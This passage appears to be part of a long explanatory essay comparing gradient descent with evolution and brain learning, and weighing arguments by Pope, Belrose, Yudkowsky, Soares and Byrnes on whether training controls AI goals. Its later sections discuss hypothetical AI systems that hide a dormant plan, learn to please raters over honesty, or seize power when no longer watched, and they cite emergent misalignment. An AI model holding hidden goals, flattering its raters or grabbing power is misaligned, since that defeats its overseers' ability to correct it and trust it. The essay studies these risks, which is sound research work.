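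### Three ways the brain might learn

None of these arguments depends on whether synapses receive accurate errors, but the similarity between the signals does. The table shows, for three possibilities, whether AI training is closer to lifetime learning than to evolution. "AI training" here mainly means pretraining, in which a language model predicts each token of a text.

| If brains learn mainly by | Bandwidth | Precision | What the signal measures |
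|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate gradients | Closer | Closer | Closer |
| Target learning | Closer | Closer, but by less | Probably closer |
| Broadcast reward | Closer over a lifetime, not per signal | Not clearly closer | Closer to reinforcement learning than to pretraining |

If O'Reilly or Max's group is right and the cortex approximates gradients, each synapse gets its own correction, whereas natural selection uses one number per animal. Even rough corrections would be much more precise than random search. An update 60 degrees away from the gradient still has half its length along the gradient, while a random change to a million synapses typically has less than a thousandth. In O'Reilly's theory, the signal also measures the difference between what the brain predicted and what happened, which is close to what pretraining measures.

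Target learning also gives neurons separate instructions, but these can differ considerably from the gradient. Suppose two neurons each drive their own output, through connections of strength 0.5 and 2, and both outputs are too low by 1. Backpropagation gives the neurons corrections of 0.5 and 2. Target learning divides by the connection strengths, so it gives corrections of 2 and 0.5, which point 62 degrees away from backpropagation's. If both methods change the neurons' activity by the same small amount overall, target learning reduces the loss 47% as much as backpropagation does.

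Nobody knows where the targets in target learning come from, and their source determines what the learning signal measures. If they come from the senses, they resemble the next token in a text. If they come from another brain area, the process is more like training a student model on a teacher's scores. Either signal is closer to the one in AI training than natural selection's count of descendants is.

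The comparison is much weaker if brains rely mostly on a broadcast reward. Suppose a child gets one meaningful reward or disappointment a minute for 16 hours a day. That makes seven million signals by the age of 20, or at most seven million bits if each is simply good or bad. In the earlier example of 10,000 animals, selection could add no more than 600 bits in a generation. A language model trained on ten trillion tokens, at around one bit each, could receive ten trillion bits. These are upper limits on different kinds of information, so the ratios mean little, but lifetime learning would clearly fall between selection and pretraining. It would be close to reinforcement learning in scale, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million graded answers.

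If the brain learned by varying the activity of a million neurons at random and broadcasting the result, its updates would be less precise than those of reinforcement learning, which uses backpropagation to turn a reward into a separate correction for each weight. Only about a thousandth of each update would lie along the gradient, which would make the brain more like evolution strategies. Its reward would still measure something different from fitness, because innate circuits reward food, warmth and company as they occur, whereas offspring can be fully counted only at the end of a life.

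In a real brain, the broadcast signal may carry more than a single number. The *Asterisk* article reports that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to a tutor's song or further from it. Each note therefore gets its own score, much as a teacher model can score each token. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals.

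The mouse experiment counts against the third possibility, at least in one part of the cortex, but neither it nor the scanner study distinguishes between the other two. Different parts of the brain may also use different rules. The cortex could learn from detailed errors while the basal ganglia learn from reward.

### What Pope needs from the brain

In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope says that brains use a "local, non-gradient based" process, and takes this as evidence that such rules can compete with gradient descent. He is more certain than the evidence allows, since a rule can be local and still approximate the gradient. But his comparison between gradient descent and lifetime learning doesn't depend on whether brains approximate the gradient. It requires only that brains update often, that the updates change what the brain has learned, and that the results aren't passed on genetically,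 all of which would be true even of a brain that learned from a single broadcast reward.

Evolution strategies use a training signal closer to evolution's than backpropagation's is, but they change the weights that store a model's knowledge, and developers keep the changed weights. By Pope's reasoning, they too correspond to learning within a lifetime.

His explanation of why people like ice cream doesn't depend on gradients either. When someone eats it, innate circuits produce a reward, and the person becomes more likely to seek it out. Any rule that strengthens the synapses responsible would have this effect.

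Pope needs a closer resemblance between brains and AI systems when he uses human learning to predict the details of AI training. He argues that brains and leading AI systems both learn mostly by prediction, with a little reinforcement, and that few other processes can produce a capable mind. But how far a learner applies a lesson to new situations can depend on the learning rule as well as the reward. On the same model, evolution strategies and GRPO reached similar accuracy through almost perpendicular changes to the weights, so a person and a language model could also learn the same lesson and apply it differently in new situations.

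Pope himself notes that people learn from far less data than GPT-4 did, and he concludes that more data-efficient designs must exist. The difference could come from the brain's learning rule, its structure or its innate training signals. Until researchers know which, they can't tell how much of what people learn from a given experience would also be learned by an AI system.

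## Whether a richer training signal gives more control over goals

Comparisons with evolution and the brain matter to AI safety mainly because of what they suggest about control. Writers on the subject take four main positions on whether a more detailed training signal lets developers choose a system's goals:

- Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that gradient descent acts directly on the circuits behind behaviour, so whoever picks the data and rewards shapes the goals.
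- Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the extra detail makes humanlike values less likely, because gradient descent can store solutions that were too complicated for genes.
- A third group argues that goals go wrong in new situations, so close control during training doesn't settle the matter.
- Those who compare training with selective breeding argue that the choice of what to reward matters more than the amount of information in the signal.

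### Acting directly on the circuits

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes quotes the essay at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Belrose and Pope point out that parents can influence a child's brain only from outside, through rewards, punishments and example, yet most people turn out reasonably kind. They argue that an algorithm with access to every synapse could calculate the changes that would produce a desired behaviour, and that gradient descent has this kind of access to a neural network. If an AI system were secretly planning a murder, they say, gradient descent would make the plan less likely, because it could repurpose the circuits involved to improve performance.

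Soares objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having a network's weights is very different from understanding them. Pope replied that the argument was about optimisation. He wrote that calculating changes from the inside controls a system better than rewarding it from the outside, even if nobody knows how the system works. The two-weight network supports his point, since backpropagation corrected both weights without anyone having to interpret the intermediate unit.

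Backpropagation needs a target. It can be used to calculate the changes that make a model give an honest answer to a particular question, but to make the model honest in general, someone has to supply data and a loss that favor honesty over clever dishonesty. In training from human ratings, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and the language model then trains on its scores. The gradient is calculated from those scores, including any mistakes in them.

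The murder example also depends on the plan affecting the loss or occupying weights that training needs for something else. A dormant plan might do neither. Large networks can have spare capacity, and the same circuits might help a model predict the plots of crime novels, which training would reward. Byrnes points out that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. He suspects this is because the brain adjusts desires with a cruder method than gradient descent, so the human case doesn't show that a language model could do the same.

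Byrnes also disputes the lesson about children. He thinks people are mostly kind because of innate drives, and that crediting parents with this is almost as absurd as crediting them with a child's four-chambered heart. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode to write down, and nobody knows what those lines are. Human ratings don't supply these drives, because ratings capture what adults prefer. An adult's sense of humour, for example, is very different from the innate reaction that makes a baby laugh. If Byrnes is right, success in raising children is weak evidence about how a learner without those drives would turn out, though he adds that this is no argument for doom.

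His larger reservation is that the essay applies only to systems trained like today's language models. A system that kept learning as it thought could reach new conclusions without new input, so choosing its data would give developers less control over what it learned.

### A narrow genome and honest people

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same difference between genes and weights. They think the small genome favoured real honesty over elaborate deceit, partly because our ancestors had to look honest before they were clever enough to tell when lying was safe. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they concede that gradient descent has "some bias toward simpler" solutions, but say it searches far more widely than natural selection.

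Their "wild guess" is that Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model from 2024 with 405 billion weights, consists mostly of a huge number of fairly shallow patterns that overlap and interact. The model has 126 layers, each with about four operations that must happen in order, so it can take only about 500 sequential steps to produce each token. In August 2025 they added that newer models seemed less shallow, and that models which write out their reasoning can take many more steps.

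They also argue that a model trained on human text need not come to share human feelings. Someone who had to predict what aliens would say could learn how a drunk alien talks without getting drunk. In the same way, a model can learn to predict friendly behaviour without becoming friendly.

The supplement contains a good reason to doubt that the genome's narrowness did much to make humans kind. It notes that most evolved species aren't like humans in this respect, citing lions, which routinely kill the cubs of others. A lion's genome is about as small as ours, so a small genome isn't enough to produce kindness, although it may have helped in a species that depended on long-term cooperation. Yudkowsky and Soares do say that human love and friendship depended on particular features of our ancestors' lives.

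### How much genomes and networks can store

The human genome's 6 billion bits, two for each of its 3 billion bases, come to 750 megabytes.

The capacity of a language model is harder to measure. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings. These contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They increased the amount of data until the models could store no more, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

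An earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), used made-up facts and found a limit of two bits per weight when the model saw each fact 1,000 times. With only 100 exposures the figure falls to one bit, according to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two studies into a range of two to four bits. For 405 billion weights, the estimates come to:

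| Bits per weight | Total storage | Multiple of the genome's 750 MB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 GB | 68 |
| 2 | 101 GB | 135 |
| 3.6 | 182 GB | 243 |

These figures are rough. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion weights, so the last row applies their result to a model 270 times larger. The genome's 750 megabytes is its raw capacity, and much of the genome is repetitive DNA, so the difference in useful storage is probably greater than the table shows.

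Comparing Llama's weights with the genome supports the claim that gradient descent can store many more special cases than genes can. But if the genome corresponds to training code, as Pope argues, the weights should be compared with synapses, and a brain has roughly 250 times as many synapses as Llama has weights. People have more than enough capacity to learn when a lie will go unnoticed, yet many stay honest. If the genome's limited capacity protected human honesty, it must have done so by keeping innate drives simple, because it didn't stop people from learning almost anything.

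A model's storage capacity also has to be compared with the size of its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with eight billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that, so it can memorise only a small part of the text. In their experiments, models memorised text until they reached capacity, then began to learn general patterns instead.

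Developers use much less data to shape a model's character, and a large model could store it as special cases, though it doesn't necessarily do so. GPT-4o could easily have learned the 6,000 examples of insecure code as a habit confined to code, but it became misaligned on other subjects too.

### Whether trained networks prefer simple solutions

When a network has more capacity than it needs to fit its training data, many different settings of its weights will fit. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) asked how well a network chosen at random from these settings would do on new data. They used small image classifiers in which every weight was either +1 or −1. Guessing weights until a network fit the data would have taken far too long, so they used a random walk that changed a few weights at a time and favoured kinds of network it had rarely visited.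 From this they estimated how accuracy on new images was distributed among the networks that labelled every training image correctly.

For a network with 75,958 weights that learned to recognise handwritten digits, accuracy on new images was:

| Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Each label is one of ten digits, so the labels of 600 images contain about 2,000 bits. The weights can hold almost 76,000, far more than the network needed to memorise the labels. A typical solution still got three-quarters of new images right, compared with 10% for guessing, so the network's design already favours solutions that generalise. Gradient descent favours them further, though its advantage shrank with more data in most comparisons. Pakman and colleagues caution that their networks are very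 different from large modern ones.

This counts against the idea that networks fill spare capacity with arbitrary special cases by default. Greater size may even help. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that larger networks are often more strongly biased toward simple solutions, and that transformers typically learn simple interactions between inputs before complex ones.

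*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a result closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Each picture came from a small network that turned a pixel's position into a colour. The paper compares a bred network that draws a skull with a network trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The bred network mostly had one mechanism for each feature, while the trained one split single features between several mechanisms and tangled unrelated features together, which the paper compares to badly organised software.

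Something other than gradient descent may explain the difference. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, and the search had no fixed target image. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms to produce the same disorder if they have to reach a single fixed objective.

Ordinary training also seems not to reach the simplest useful solution. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) found that adding a penalty for complexity consistently improved performance on new data, on tasks including image and text classification. It also notes that proofs of a preference for simplicity mostly cover restricted cases and don't extend directly to deep networks.

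What counts as simple depends on the measure, and a goal that is short to state in English may be complicated for a network to represent. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers gave a network random weights and recorded which yes-or-no rule it computed. A rule's probability roughly halved with each extra bit a standard compression algorithm needed to describe it. But the paper rejects the suggestion that this reveals a universal standard of simplicity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that nobody has proved that a simpler individual model will generalise better.

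### When the simple rule is the wrong one

A preference for simplicity helps developers only if the goal they want is the simplest one that fits the data. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that training selects what a network learns in much the same way as a compression program selects rules to describe the training data. The program uses some bits to describe a rule, and more bits for each case the rule predicts badly. In their tests on partly artificial data, networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features at about the points where an ideal compressor would.

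Suppose that a model can learn either to please its raters or to be honest. Pleasing them takes 20 bits to describe but predicts the wrong answer in 5% of training examples. Honesty takes 500 bits and always predicts the right one. Recording the errors adds about 0.29 bits per example. With 1,000 examples, pleasing the raters takes 306 bits in total, which is fewer than honesty takes. With 10,000, it takes almost 2,900, so honesty is favored. The switch to honesty comes at about 1,700 examples.

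If the raters always reward flattery, training never penalizes pleasing them, and no amount of data will make honesty the easier rule to learn. More data can even do harm. Kasetty and colleagues also describe cases where it leads a network to learn complex but unreliable cues.

The same reasoning partly supports Belrose and Pope. Compression wouldn't add a secret plot to a model that already performed well without one, because the plot would take extra information to describe. But a different goal that produced the same good behaviour in training might take no more information to describe than the intended one.

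### Building several parts at once

Gradient descent changes all the weights together, so it may be able to build structures that selection would be unlikely to produce. If a mechanism needs two new parts and neither is useful alone, selection does not favor whichever part appears first. Suppose a network computes y = w₁ · w₂ · x, with x = 1 and a target of 1. If both weights are 0.1, the output is 0.01. Gradient descent raises both weights, because increasing either one brings the output closer to the target when the other is positive. With a step size of 0.1, the output passes 0.9 after 34 steps.

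This works only because both parts already exist in a weak form. If both weights start at zero, both gradients are zero and neither weight changes. Training also gets much slower with more parts. If the output is the product of five weights that all start at 0.1, doubling them takes about 2,900 steps, compared with eight for two weights. Each small step still has to lower the loss, so gradient descent can't build something that is useless until it is complete.

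Selection can also change many genes at once, since recombination brings separate variants together, but only variants that already exist. One advantage of selection, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, is that it can try different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent adjusts numbers within a fixed design.

Gradient descent may therefore reach some complicated mechanisms more easily than evolution does, possibly including one that plans towards a goal of its own. This is a reason not to assume that trained systems will contain only what evolution could have produced, but we can't infer from it which goals such a mechanism would have.

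### Goals in new situations

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares predicts that AI systems will care in odd and specific ways about things that merely accompanied the training signal, much as people like ice cream when it is frozen but not when it has melted. He thinks an advanced system will easily work out what its developers wanted, but that it will be hard to get it to want the same thing once its circumstances and abilities have changed.

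A more detailed gradient may not give more control over a model's goals if the training situations don't distinguish between them. Suppose 1,024 different goals would all explain a model's behaviour so far. A new training situation in which half of them lead to the wrong action could rule out 512, providing one bit of information about the goal. Ten well-chosen situations, each halving the number left, would be enough to leave a single goal, if training reliably removed the others. A million situations in which all 1,024 goals lead to the same action would rule out none, even though backpropagation computed a correction for every weight each time.

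Developers can look for situations where the goals would lead to different behavior, whereas evolution involved no such search. If a model behaves badly in use, developers can add thousands of similar cases to its training. An animal breeder would have to wait generations for a useful variant to appear and spread. The richer signal helps here, but only after someone has noticed the problem or thought to test for it.

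Soares argues that training can't include the most important situation, in which an AI system could really seize power. He imagines a country that is considering making Bob its dictator and first tries him out as the mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still remove him, so his behavior is little evidence of what he would do with command of the army. Similarly, a simulated chance to seize power would be a good test of an AI system only if it reproduced everything that affected the system's choice.

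Training a model to copy human thought might not solve this either. Soares imagines a model trained on a detailed record of how the mathematician John von Neumann thought. It might reason just as he would, notice that it isn't human, and conclude that it should work out its own motives before helping anyone.

Pope disagrees about the order in which a model learns things. He argues that human values are easy to learn and easy to connect to decisions, so a system would acquire them well before it could overthrow anyone. Current models provide some evidence for this. One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that GPT-4 both understands requests and acts to carry them out, and that we would take similar behaviour in a stranger as some sign of goodwill. This is fair evidence about ordinary requests, but much weaker evidence about a situation like Bob's. Emergent misalignment also shows that behaviour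 outside the training data can change in ways developers didn't expect.

### What dog breeding suggests

The online essay on selective breeding, mentioned in the first section, uses dogs to argue that choosing the reward matters most. Over about ten thousand years, people turned wolves into animals with smaller adrenal glands, lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression.

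Breeders managed this with very little information. If a generation lasts two and a half years, ten thousand years is 4,000 generations, or 500 bytes at one bit per generation. At 600 bits per generation, the upper limit worked out earlier for a population of 10,000, the total is still only 300 kilobytes. So a low-bandwidth signal can change an animal's motives a great deal if someone chooses what it rewards. Wolves already lived in cooperative packs, which helped because breeders could strengthen existing tendencies, much as training 13 weights brought out mathematical ability that a language model already had.

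The essay's author thinks developers are better placed to control a model's goals than breeders are to control a dog's, because gradient descent can teach a model complex ideas that no dog's genes contain, such as what people want from a companion. Developers can also choose every reward, whereas the human brain's reward system sometimes reinforces cruelty or cheating.

The author admits that rewards can conflict, as when a model trained to please its users confirms their delusions. The author also admits that a superintelligent dog might not be safe, since it could decide to replace people with owners who loved dogs more, and that no analogy can substitute for experiments on trained models.

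Critics of the comparison point to traits that nobody selected for. Breeders selected pugs and bulldogs for flat faces, and the dogs struggle to breathe as a result. Tigers are orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so a tiger that is conspicuous to us is well hidden from a deer. A preference for simple solutions doesn't remove this problem. Orange was the simple solution for tigers, since mammals make reddish pigment but no green one. More bandwidth wouldn't have made tigers green either, because the deer's eyes supplied no information about the difference between orange and green.
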